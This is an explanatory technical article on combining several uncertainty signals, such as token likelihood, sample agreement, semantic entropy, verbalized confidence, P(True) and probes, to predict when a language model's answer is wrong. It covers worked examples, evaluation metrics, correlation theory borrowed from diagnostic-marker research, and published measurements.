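# Combining several uncertainty signals to predict when a language model is wrong

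## The signals, the ways to combine them, and how a gain is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Nothing in this process checks facts, so models produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations or confabulations, as fluently as true ones.

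Uncertainty estimation tries to catch a language model's errors by giving each answer an uncertainty score. A system can then withhold the most doubtful answers or, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) describes, pass them to a human operator. The score comes from the model itself, not from a reference work or a web search. The field has no agreed definition of uncertainty for language models, so *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) uses a practical one, in which a good estimator gives correct answers lower uncertainty scores than incorrect answers.

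A signal is a number computed for an answer that is meant to indicate whether the answer is correct. A hybrid estimator combines two or more signals into one score, because different signals may miss different errors. Its gain on a quality measure is its result minus that of the best single signal on the same answers. Researchers study how large this gain is and whether it persists when the task, dataset or model changes.

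### Six signals for one answer

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model replies "Canberra". Someone then asks the model the same question ten more times with random sampling. Six runs return "Canberra", one returns "The capital is Canberra", two return "Sydney" and one returns "Melbourne". These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The likelihood signal uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.72 and 0.98, their product, the sequence probability, is 0.7056. Long answers get small products whether or not they are true, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead, which is the nth root of the product for n tokens. Here it is the square root of 0.7056, or 0.84. Some papers report the logarithm of this mean, called the average log-probability, which is ln 0.84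 = −0.17. This signal requires no extra model calls, but it does require access to token probabilities, which Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that many commercial interfaces do not provide.

The simplest consistency signal is the share of samples that agree with the answer. The share is 6 out of 10 when counted by exact wording and 7 out of 10 when counted by meaning, since "The capital is Canberra" is the same answer. Researchers often compare meanings with a natural language inference model, a smaller model that classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. This signal requires only the generated text, so it works with any provider, but it takes ten extra generations and ten comparisons.

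Semantic entropy uses the same ten samples but measures the spread across all the answers. Bouchard and Chauhan pool the original answer with the samples, which gives eleven answers in groups of eight, two and one. The entropy is −(8/11 · ln 8/11 + 2/11 · ln 2/11 + 1/11 · ln 1/11) = 0.76. It would be 0 if all eleven agreed and ln 11 = 2.40 if all eleven differed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 turns the entropy into a confidence score of 0.68. Grouping can require comparing every pair of answers, which takes 55 comparisons for eleven answers.

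Another version of semantic entropy weights the groups by token probabilities, so papers classify semantic entropy differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) lists it among hybrid methods, while Bakman and colleagues list it among probability-based methods. The version computed above uses only group sizes, so it is a pure consistency signal.

Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives, such as 0.9, when a prompt asks how sure it is. The question can go in the original prompt or a follow-up turn, so it adds at most one model call. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) uses a six-point scale from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2, so many answers will get the same score.

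P(True) comes from a second prompt that gives the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The signal is the probability of the token "True", here 0.81. It requires one extra generation and access to token probabilities (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026, *UQLM*). The variant in Bakman and colleagues' comparison also includes the sampled answers in the prompt, so it requires sampling too.

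Internal-state signals need more access than any of these because they come from the network's hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at some token, often the last one of the answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. A toy probe might take three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and multiply them by learned weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−0.6) converts it to an estimated probability of 0.65 that the answer is correct. Real probes use thousands of activations. They don't require the model to generate extra answers, but they must first be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

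| Signal | Value for "Canberra" | Access needed | Extra generations | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.84 | token probabilities | 0 | no |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.70 | text | 10 | no |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 (rescaled: 0.68) | text | the same 10 | no |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.90 | text | 0 or 1 | no |
| P(True) | 0.81 | token probabilities | 1 | no |
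| Probe | 0.65 | hidden activations | 0 | yes |

A hybrid costs as much as its ingredients together, except that the consistency signals can share one set of samples.

### Putting signals on one scale

The raw values cannot be added directly. Semantic entropy rises with uncertainty while the other signals fall, so its sign has to be reversed first. The signals also have different ranges. An average log-probability has no lower limit, semantic entropy over eleven answers runs from 0 to 2.40, and stated confidence runs from 0 to 1. Even after the sign is reversed, the signal with the widest spread dominates the sum.

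Standard normalisation, or z-scoring, removes the difference in spread. It subtracts a signal's mean from the raw value and divides the result by the signal's standard deviation, with both measured on a calibration set of answers. The table below gives the z-scores for "Canberra" and for an answer to another question, where ten of the eleven replies agreed but the tokens had lower probabilities.

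| Signal, higher meaning more confident | Mean | Standard deviation | "Canberra", raw | "Canberra", z | Other answer, raw | Other answer, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.30 | 0.13 | −0.17 | +1.0 | −0.43 | −1.0 |
| Semantic entropy, sign reversed | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.76 | +0.4 | −0.30 | +1.2 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.90 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | −0.03 | +0.9 | 0.17 | −0.3 |

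The raw sum ranks the other answer higher because entropy varies over a much wider range than the log-probabilities. After normalisation, "Canberra" comes out ahead. Normalisation also shows that the stated confidence of 0.90 is slightly below average for a model that usually states 0.92.

Unlike z-scoring, isotonic regression requires knowing which calibration answers were right. It fits a step function that never decreases and lies as close as possible to the right-or-wrong labels. For example, suppose eight labelled answers have likelihood scores of 0.52, 0.61, 0.68, 0.73, 0.81, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.94, and the third, fifth, sixth and eighth are correct. Wherever a wrong answer follows a right one, the method averages neighbouring labels until the values no longer decrease. The result is 0 for the two lowest scores, 0.5 for the next two, 0.67 for the three from 0.81 to 0.86, and 1 for the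 highest. The score of 0.84 for "Canberra" falls among those three and becomes 0.67, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. All scores on one step become equal, so the method discards their order. Eight labels are far too few in practice; Bakman and colleagues use 100.

Chauhan and colleagues use a simpler method. They define every signal to lie between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more confidence, and combine the signals without further calibration. The signals then have the same direction and range, but their spreads can still differ. For example, one signal might rarely fall below 0.9. Unlike a plain average, a combiner with learned weights can compensate for this difference.

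### Combination rules

Only a few rules for combining signals are in use, and most can be illustrated with the "Canberra" example, which has a likelihood score of 0.84 and an agreement score of 0.70.

- A sum or mean adds the scores, usually after normalisation; the mean here is 0.77.
- A product multiplies them, giving 0.59, so that one low score pulls the whole down. The best-known case is CoCoA, which multiplies length-normalised sequence probability by the average similarity between the answer and the samples.
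- An either/or rule flags an answer as soon as one signal falls below its threshold: with both thresholds at 0.75, the agreement score alone flags "Canberra".
- Routing lets one signal, or the type of question, decide which other signal to use, for instance by drawing samples only when the likelihood score is below 0.9.
- A weighted average gives each signal its own share; weights of 0.3 for likelihood and 0.7 for agreement yield 0.74.
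- Logistic regression multiplies each signal by a learned weight, which may be negative, adds a constant and passes the total through the logistic function. With weights of 2 and 5 and a constant of −4, the result is 0.76.
- Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each a series of threshold tests, and can therefore learn conditions such as "count stated confidence only if the samples agree".

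A weighted average with preset weights is a fixed formula. It becomes a trained combiner once somebody tunes the weights on graded answers, as Bouchard and Chauhan do by searching for the weights with the best ranking performance. A plain average of isotonically calibrated signals is harder to classify, because isotonic regression has already used labels. An average of z-scores uses no labels, although the calibration answers still have to resemble those the system will handle later.

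### Three measures of quality

Every measure requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. For factual questions, researchers usually compare the answer with a reference, often using another language model as the judge. Chauhan and colleagues checked their judge against two human annotators on 400 short answers. It agreed with one on 98.8% of the answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%.

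AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose a signal gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the signal orders five correctly and fails on the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a gain of one point (0.01) means one more pair in every hundred is in the right order.

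The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, measures what happens when a system discards the most doubtful answers first. With the same five answers, accuracy is 3/5 before any rejection. It becomes 3/4 after one rejection, 2/3 after two, and 1 after three and after four. The average of the five values is 0.803. A perfect ordering would throw out both incorrect answers first and average 0.87, while random rejection would stay at 0.60. PRR is the share of the possible improvement that the signal achieves:

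(0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) = 0.75

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) defines the ratio this way, subtracting the area under the random curve from both areas. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, give a formula without this subtraction, which would produce 0.92 here. They also mention that PRR turns negative when correct answers get the higher uncertainty, which is possible only with the subtraction. Their remark that PRR needs no yes-or-no verdicts matters more for comparing tasks, because it means PRR also works for translation and summarisation, where quality comes in degrees.

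AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from actual accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, answers that score 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. The usual method sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. For example, if five answers score 0.9 and three are correct, the gap is 0.3. If five more score 0.4 and two are correct, the gap is 0, and the ECE over all ten answers is 0.15.

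Ranking and calibration are separate properties of a signal. In that batch of ten answers, half are correct, so a useless signal that always returned 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) treats them as two tasks, though it adds that a better estimator generally calibrates better too. A combiner fitted on labelled answers learns to output probabilities, whereas raw cosine similarity is not a probability. Part of any ECE advantage a hybrid has over raw signals therefore comes from the labels, and a fairer comparison is with the best single signal after isotonic regression on the same labels.

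### The baseline behind a gain

"Best single signal" can mean several things, and which meaning is used can change a gain into a loss. Suppose a team has three signals and a hybrid with the following AUROC values.

| | Held-out answers | Test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid | | 0.82 |

If the team picks its baseline using the test answers, it picks P(True), and the hybrid loses by one point. If it uses held-out answers instead, it picks likelihood, and the same hybrid wins by four points. Chauhan and colleagues choose their baseline on the test set and call it "optimistic", because nobody could make that choice in practice. They argue that their gains would be at least as large against a realistically chosen signal. Selection on the test answers can also favor the hybrid, as when a study tries four combiners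 and reports the one that did best on those answers.

Choosing the best single signal on held-out answers requires labels. Chauhan and colleagues observe that these labels are also enough to train a combiner, so comparing the two requires little extra annotation. The baseline also uses labels when it is itself a trained signal. Bakman and colleagues combine 19 methods, two of which, including a probe, learn from labelled answers, and they repeat their test without those two.

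The number of samples matters at least as much. A hybrid that draws ten extra answers will often beat a signal that reads a single generation, but the gain may come from the extra samples rather than the combination. Figures from Chauhan and colleagues show how much the gain depends on the baseline. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their best hybrid reaches an AUROC of 0.863, which is 32 points above the best single-generation likelihood signal (0.542) and about 2 points above the best text-only signal (0.845). For GPT-4o on a set of mathematics problems, the hybrid reaches 0.853, which is 1.4 points above the likelihood signal and 5.5 points above the best text-only signal. Comparing a hybrid only with likelihood signals, or only with text-only signals, can therefore inflate its gain, depending on the model and the task.

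Sample counts also differ between studies. Bouchard and Chauhan draw 15 candidate answers per question, Chauhan and colleagues draw 10, and the usage examples for the UQLM package draw 5. With 5 samples, the share that agree can take only six values, so many answers get the same score, and a hybrid that adds a continuous likelihood score may gain by breaking those ties. The same hybrid has less to gain over a baseline with 15 samples.

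## When theory says a second signal should help

Before language models existed, medical statisticians studied whether a second blood marker would improve a diagnostic test. Their mathematics also applies here, with correct answers in place of patients with the disease and signals in place of markers. The central result is in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (Su and Liu, 1993), which derives the weighted sum of markers that best separates two groups when the markers follow normal distributions. For two signals, the gain depends on how strong each signal is and how closely the two are correlated.

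### Two signals with normal scores

Suppose that a signal's scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation among correct and incorrect answers, and that correct answers score d standard deviations higher on average. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The pair is in the right order when this difference is positive, so

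AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 1, the AUROC is Φ(0.707) = 0.760. That is a realistic strength. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC values on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which corresponds to d between 0.74 and 1.47.

A second signal has its own separation, d2, and a correlation r with the first, measured within each class. This r shows whether, among correct answers, those with a high likelihood score also tend to have a high agreement score, and likewise among incorrect ones. The correlation over all answers is higher because both signals rise with correctness, so they move together even if they have nothing else in common. If half the answers are correct and both signals have d = 1, r = 0 gives an overall correlation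 of 0.2, and r = 0.5 gives 0.6. A correlation measured over a mix of correct and incorrect answers therefore overstates the within-class correlation, which is the one that matters here.

A weighted sum of the two signals, with weights w1 and w2, has the separation

(w1·d1 + w2·d2) / √(w1² + w2² + 2r·w1·w2).

The best weights are proportional to d1 − r·d2 for the first signal and d2 − r·d1 for the second. Putting them in gives

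d² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²),

which is the formula that Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, derive from Su and Liu's result. Equal weights, which amount to a plain average, give d = (d1 + d2)/√(2(1 + r)). The table applies both formulas to a pair of equally strong signals and to a pair in which the second is much weaker. The better signal alone always scores 0.760.

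| Within-class correlation r | d1 = d2 = 1, best weights (same as plain average) | d1 = 1, d2 = 0.4, best weights | d1 = 1, d2 = 0.4, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.777 | 0.758 |
| 0.4 | 0.801 | 0.760 | 0.723 |
| 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.716 |
| 0.7 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| 0.9 | 0.766 | 0.859 | 0.694 |

For equally strong signals, the gain is 8 points when they are independent, about 3 points at r = 0.5 and less than 1 point at r = 0.9. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study, similarly reports that the benefit of combining markers faded in simulations at correlations of 0.7 and above, but it does not include those simulations. Negative correlations would be better still, but they seem unlikely when all the signals track the same model's confidence.

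When the signals are normally distributed among both correct and incorrect answers, with the same variances and correlations in each group, a more elaborate combiner such as a tree ensemble can at best match the best weighted sum. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, cite an earlier proof that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a set of signal values is among correct answers than among incorrect ones. Under these assumptions, a weighted sum gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio.

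### When the second signal is weaker

For the unequal pair, the best weight on the weaker signal is exactly zero at r = 0.4, since d2 − r·d1 = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Correct answers score one standard deviation higher than wrong ones on the first signal. Given the correlation of 0.4, we would therefore expect them to score 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second signal, and that is the actual difference. The second signal is informative by itself, with an AUROC of 0.611, but it adds nothing to the first.

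A plain average at r = 0.4 still gives the weaker signal half the weight, and the AUROC drops to 0.723, nearly 4 points below the better signal alone. In general, a plain average beats the better signal only if d2/d1 is greater than √(2(1 + r)) − 1, so the more the signals overlap, the closer they must be in quality. If the better signal scores 0.760, the other must score above 0.615 at r = 0, 0.698 at r = 0.5 and 0.749 at r = 0.9.

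*A theoretical and experimental analysis of linear combiners for multiple classifier systems* (Fumera and Roli, 2005) studies the same choice for classifiers, using error rate instead of AUROC. There too, the performance of an average depends on how good the individual classifiers are and how their outputs correlate. *Analysis of error-reject trade-off in linearly combined multiple classifiers* (Fumera and Roli, 2004) extends the comparison of simple and weighted averages to systems that may decline to answer, which is closer to how uncertainty scores are used. Both analyses assume ideal weights, and the 2005 paper sets aside the problem of estimating them. In practice, the weights are estimated from labelled answers, and with few labels they vary a lot from one sample to the next. A simple average has no such estimation error, so it can perform better when the signals are close in strength,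 even though the formula ranks it slightly lower.

Above r = 0.4 the best weight on the weaker signal turns negative and the AUROC rises again, to 0.859 at r = 0.9. A weak signal can help by measuring the noise in a strong one. Answer length, for example, is part of the noise in the raw sequence probability. Even if length had no connection with correctness (d2 = 0), correcting for it would raise the AUROC of a signal with d1 = 1 from 0.760 to 0.881 if the two had a correlation of 0.8, positive or negative. Fumera and Roli allow only non-negative weights, which rules out this kind of correction, and so does a plain average.

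Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues cite a case from ovarian cancer screening. Among 28 candidates to accompany the standard marker, the one that improved the combined test most had an AUROC of only 0.598 on its own, while others reached about 0.8. It was also the only one negatively correlated with the standard marker. For two markers of unequal strength, the worst case in their formula is a correlation of r = d2/d1, where d1 and d2 are the strengths of the stronger and weaker markers. They describe independence as the worst case, which is correct only if the weaker marker has no predictive value on its own.

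One medical study appears to reach the opposite conclusion about correlation. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, the AUROC of a two-predictor model rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between the predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. The study held each predictor's weight in the joint model fixed, so a higher correlation meant that each predictor separated the groups better by itself. For uncertainty signals, researchers know the AUROC of each signal and want the AUROC of the pair, so they should hold the separations d1 and d2 fixed instead.

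### More than two signals

The average of n signals, each with d = 1 and every pair correlated at r, has d² = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). If the signals are independent, d² grows without limit as n increases, but at r = 0.5 it stays below 2 for any n, so the AUROC stays below Φ(1) = 0.841. Two independent signals reach that AUROC.

Useful error detection needs a very high AUROC. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates that a model with a 25% error rate and a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Reaching 0.95 would take six independent signals with d = 1, and no number of such signals would be enough if they were correlated at 0.5.

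*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) combines four signals from a single run of particle decoding, which develops several candidate answers in parallel. The gain is modest, as the formula predicts for overlapping signals. A direct measurement of the signals' correlation would be stronger evidence, but the AUROC values allow a rough estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, one signal, an entropy computed over whole candidate answers, reached 0.844, and a logistic regression on all four reached 0.878. Four equally good signals would produce this gain if every pair had a within-class correlation of about 0.67. The signals are probably not equally good, so this figure is only a guide. Adding the entropy signal to the other three helped in all eight settings tested, by between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

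### Where the normal model fails

The formulas assume normally distributed signals, and many signals are not normal. Token probabilities and stated confidence often pile up near 1 with a long tail of lower values. This skew does not matter for a single signal, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but it matters once two signals are summed. Suppose one answer has a likelihood score of 0.99 and an agreement score of 0.50, and another has 0.80 and 0.65. The average ranks the first answer higher (0.745 against 0.725), but the product ranks the second higher (0.52 against 0.495). A product rule such as CoCoA's ranks answers by the sum of the logarithms of their scores, so the formulas apply to it if those logarithms, rather than the scores themselves, are roughly normal.

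Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues tested how well the pattern holds when markers are skewed. In simulations with mildly skewed markers, negative correlation remained the best case, as the normal model predicts. With strong skew (coefficients of 1.5 to 2.5, where a symmetric distribution has 0), they could no longer tell which sign of correlation helped. That simulation could not vary the correlation while keeping the second marker's strength constant, so its design may partly explain the unclear result. Data from 44 patients with pancreatic cancer and 38 controls gave similar results, although the sample is small. They recommend transforming skewed markers before combining them. Liu, Liu and Halabi likewise warn in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that weights derived for normal scores can lose much of their efficiency on other distributions.

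The correlation between the signals may also differ between correct and incorrect answers. For example, the signals might be strongly correlated on correct answers and weakly correlated on incorrect ones. If the standard deviations stay equal, the same formula gives the best weighted sum, with r replaced by the average of the two correlations. However, a weighted sum is no longer the best possible rule, and a combiner with a curved decision boundary can improve on it.

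A signal can be useful even if higher values don't consistently make an answer more or less likely to be correct. Suppose 80% of correct answers are medium length, 10% short and 10% long, while 20% of incorrect answers are medium length, 40% short and 40% long. Ranking answers by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, so d would be 0 under the normal model. Predicting that medium-length answers are correct and the rest are wrong gives an AUROC of 0.80. Decision trees can learn this rule from labelled answers, but a weighted sum cannot express it unless someone first recodes length as distance from the middle.

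### Coarse scores and ties

When a signal takes very few values, a second signal can help just by ordering the tied answers. In the extreme case, a system draws two answers to each question and records only whether they agree. Suppose they agree for 90% of the questions that the model answers correctly and 57% of those it gets wrong. For a random pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the signal can rank the correct answer higher, rank it lower, or leave the two tied.

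| Outcome for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct answer has agreement (right order) | 0.90 × 0.43 = 0.387 |
| Both have agreement, or neither has (tie) | 0.90 × 0.57 + 0.10 × 0.43 = 0.556 |
| Only the incorrect answer has agreement (wrong order) | 0.10 × 0.57 = 0.057 |

Since ties count half, the AUROC is 0.387 + 0.278 = 0.665. If a likelihood score breaks the ties and orders 70% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.387 + 0.7 × 0.556 = 0.776, a gain of 11 points. All of the gain comes from the tied pairs, because the hybrid keeps the agreement signal's ordering of every other pair.

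The gain equals the share of tied pairs multiplied by the amount by which the second signal's accuracy on those pairs exceeds 0.5. Here that is 0.556 × 0.2, or about 11 points. If more samples reduced the tied share to 0.15, the same likelihood score would add only 3 points.

Stated confidence is coarse as well. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. It gave only eight different values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. The researchers then replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by each digit's probability, which produced 630 distinct values on the same data. If the model wrote "95" but gave some probability to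 8 as the first digit, for example, the new score falls below 95.

Across four classification datasets, the finer score had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the original. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The practical benefit was larger at some thresholds. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a system using the original score had to reject 39.7% of its predictions, because more than a tenth of all predictions shared a single score and had to be rejected together. With the finer score, it had to reject 28.1%.

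Coarse scores also make comparisons fragile. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when they drew straight lines between the few available thresholds, but last when they drew steps, which lowered its score from 0.808 to 0.683. They argue for steps, which is the right choice if a system has to accept or reject a tied group as a whole. A hybrid that includes a continuous signal scores almost the same under either convention, so its apparent gain over a coarse signal can depend on which convention the evaluator uses.

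### The ceiling from shared blind spots

Some wrong answers may look just like correct ones on every available signal. Let q be their share among the wrong answers, and pick a random correct and a random incorrect answer. With probability q the incorrect one belongs to this group. Its signal values then come from the same distribution as those of correct answers, so any score computed from them has an even chance of ordering the pair correctly. With probability 1 − q it belongs to the rest, where the best conceivable score always gets the order right. The AUROC of any combination is therefore at most

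(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

With q = 0.2 the limit is 0.90, and with q = 0.4 it is 0.80. The proof does not assume normally distributed scores or a weighted sum, so it covers every combiner, however much labelled data it was trained on. The earlier AUROC of 0.95 is impossible if more than a tenth of the errors belong to this group. Below the limit, such errors also reduce the gain from combining. Two independent signals that gain 8.1 points on the other errors gain only 6.5 points overall when q = 0.2.

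Only errors that every signal misses count towards q. If likelihood and agreement each miss 30% of errors, and they miss the same ones, the limit is 0.85. If their misses are independent, both signals miss only 9% of errors and the limit rises to 0.955. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of one signal catching errors that another misses. When Qwen 2.5-7B answered trivia questions, some of its wrong answers had low token entropy, which suggests confidence, but stood out in the geometry of the model's hidden activations.

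Signals may fail together when a model has learned something false, because it will repeat the falsehood with high probability in every sample. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes hallucinations to four causes: false stored knowledge, missing knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness, and unfaithful generation. It argues that uncertainty signals can often catch errors from the last three, and recommends correcting false stored knowledge by looking facts up or editing the model's knowledge.

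In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further samples for every wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. They then tested how well each signal separated these errors from correct answers, and did the same for the remaining, inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROC values over four models and two question sets.

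| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected them for their agreement. Likelihood did little better than guessing on several of the sets, so adding it to semantic entropy would recover few of these errors. P(True) and the probe could still partly distinguish self-consistent errors from correct answers. If some signal reaches an AUROC of s on this group, the limit becomes 1 − q(1 − s). With q = 0.3, it is 0.85 for s = 0.5 and 0.91 for s = 0.7.

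A second model can help detect errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825, the probe on Llama3.1-70B scored 0.874, and a tuned weighted average of the two scored 0.879. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, tuning gave the original probe a weight of zero, as expected under the normal model when the stronger signal already contains the weaker one's information.

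The value of q is hard to estimate. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong after a small change to the prompt, such as phrasing the request like a schoolchild's. Between 10% and 40% of these errors lay above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. These shares overstate q because an answer above the threshold may still differ from typical correct answers, and the three signals did not necessarily miss the same errors.

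Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues in newer and larger models, which the study did not include, the limit on how well any combination of a model's own signals can predict its errors will fall even as the model makes fewer of them.

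## Measurements of how much the signals overlap

Researchers have looked for evidence of overlap by correlating the scores of two signals, counting the errors that one signal misses, and measuring how much a combined score improves when they add a signal to it. The AUROC values of two signals don't show how closely the signals correlate within each class or what share of errors both miss.

### Rank correlation

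Kendall's tau measures how similarly two signals rank the same questions. It is the share of question pairs that both signals rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a model's stated confidence in its answers to three questions is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the shares of samples that agree with those answers are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.7. The signals rank two of the three pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

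Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, calculated tau between verbalized confidence and the share of samples that give the most common answer. They tested three open models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on 17 tasks in mathematics, other technical subjects and the humanities. Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time. They then drew smaller sets of samples from these ten, and averaged stated confidence only over the samples that gave the most common answer.

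Tau was low with few samples and rose with more. It was lower in mathematics than in the other subjects, especially with few samples. With two samples, a plain average of the two signals beat verbalized confidence by 11 points in mathematics and by about 4 points elsewhere. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals carry different information early in sampling and converge as more samples are drawn.

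However, this tau is calculated over correct and incorrect answers together, so it can rise even if the overlap within each group stays the same. Both signals became better at telling right from wrong as the number of samples increased. In mathematics, going from two samples to eight raised the AUROC of verbalized confidence from 0.734 to 0.814 and that of agreement from 0.706 to 0.794. If both signals are normally distributed, half the answers are correct, and the correlation within each group stays at 0.3, these gains alone would raise the ordinary correlation over all answers from 0.40 to 0.49. Calculating tau separately for correct and incorrect answers would remove this effect.

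Ties also limit tau when there are few samples. With two samples, the agreement share can only be 0.5 or 1. If the samples agree on 80% of questions, only 32% of question pairs have different agreement scores. Tau then cannot exceed 0.32, even if stated confidence and agreement order all of those pairs the same way. The usual correction for ties raises this limit only to 0.57. Samples agree more often on questions that are easy for a model, which produces more ties and may explain part of the low tau in mathematics.

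Ties probably explain part of the gain as well, because agreement leaves most pairs tied and verbalized confidence puts many of them in the right order. With two samples on the largest mathematics task, verbalized confidence reached an AUROC of 0.811 and agreement reached 0.661. Two independent normal signals of that strength would reach 0.835 with the best weights, but the plain average reached 0.855, so low correlation alone cannot explain the gain.

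Low correlation does not show that a signal is useful either. A random number has a tau of about 0 with every signal, but combining it with any of them does not improve the prediction.

### Counts of missed errors

Another approach is to find the errors that one signal is bound to miss and check whether another signal catches them. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, did this for semantic entropy on seven datasets, using three GPT models and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew ten answers to each question, or twenty for a dataset of handwritten cheques. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and put answers in the same cluster if their embeddings were close enough. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers are in one cluster, even if they are all wrong.

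Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share with only one cluster ranged from 39% to 99% across datasets. It was lowest for AmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid interpretations, and highest for Financial Summaries, in which models summarise invented texts full of similar names and figures.

The researchers then scored the single-cluster questions with a likelihood signal called TopK, which averages the entropy over the most probable candidates for each token and adds the variance of the average log-probability across the sampled answers. On six of the seven datasets, the median TopK uncertainty was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. The exception was SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

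The two groups still overlapped a lot. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated single-cluster questions had lower TopK uncertainty than the median question without a hallucination. An uninformative signal would put about 50% below that median, so TopK was clearly useful on the best dataset and useless by this measure on the worst.

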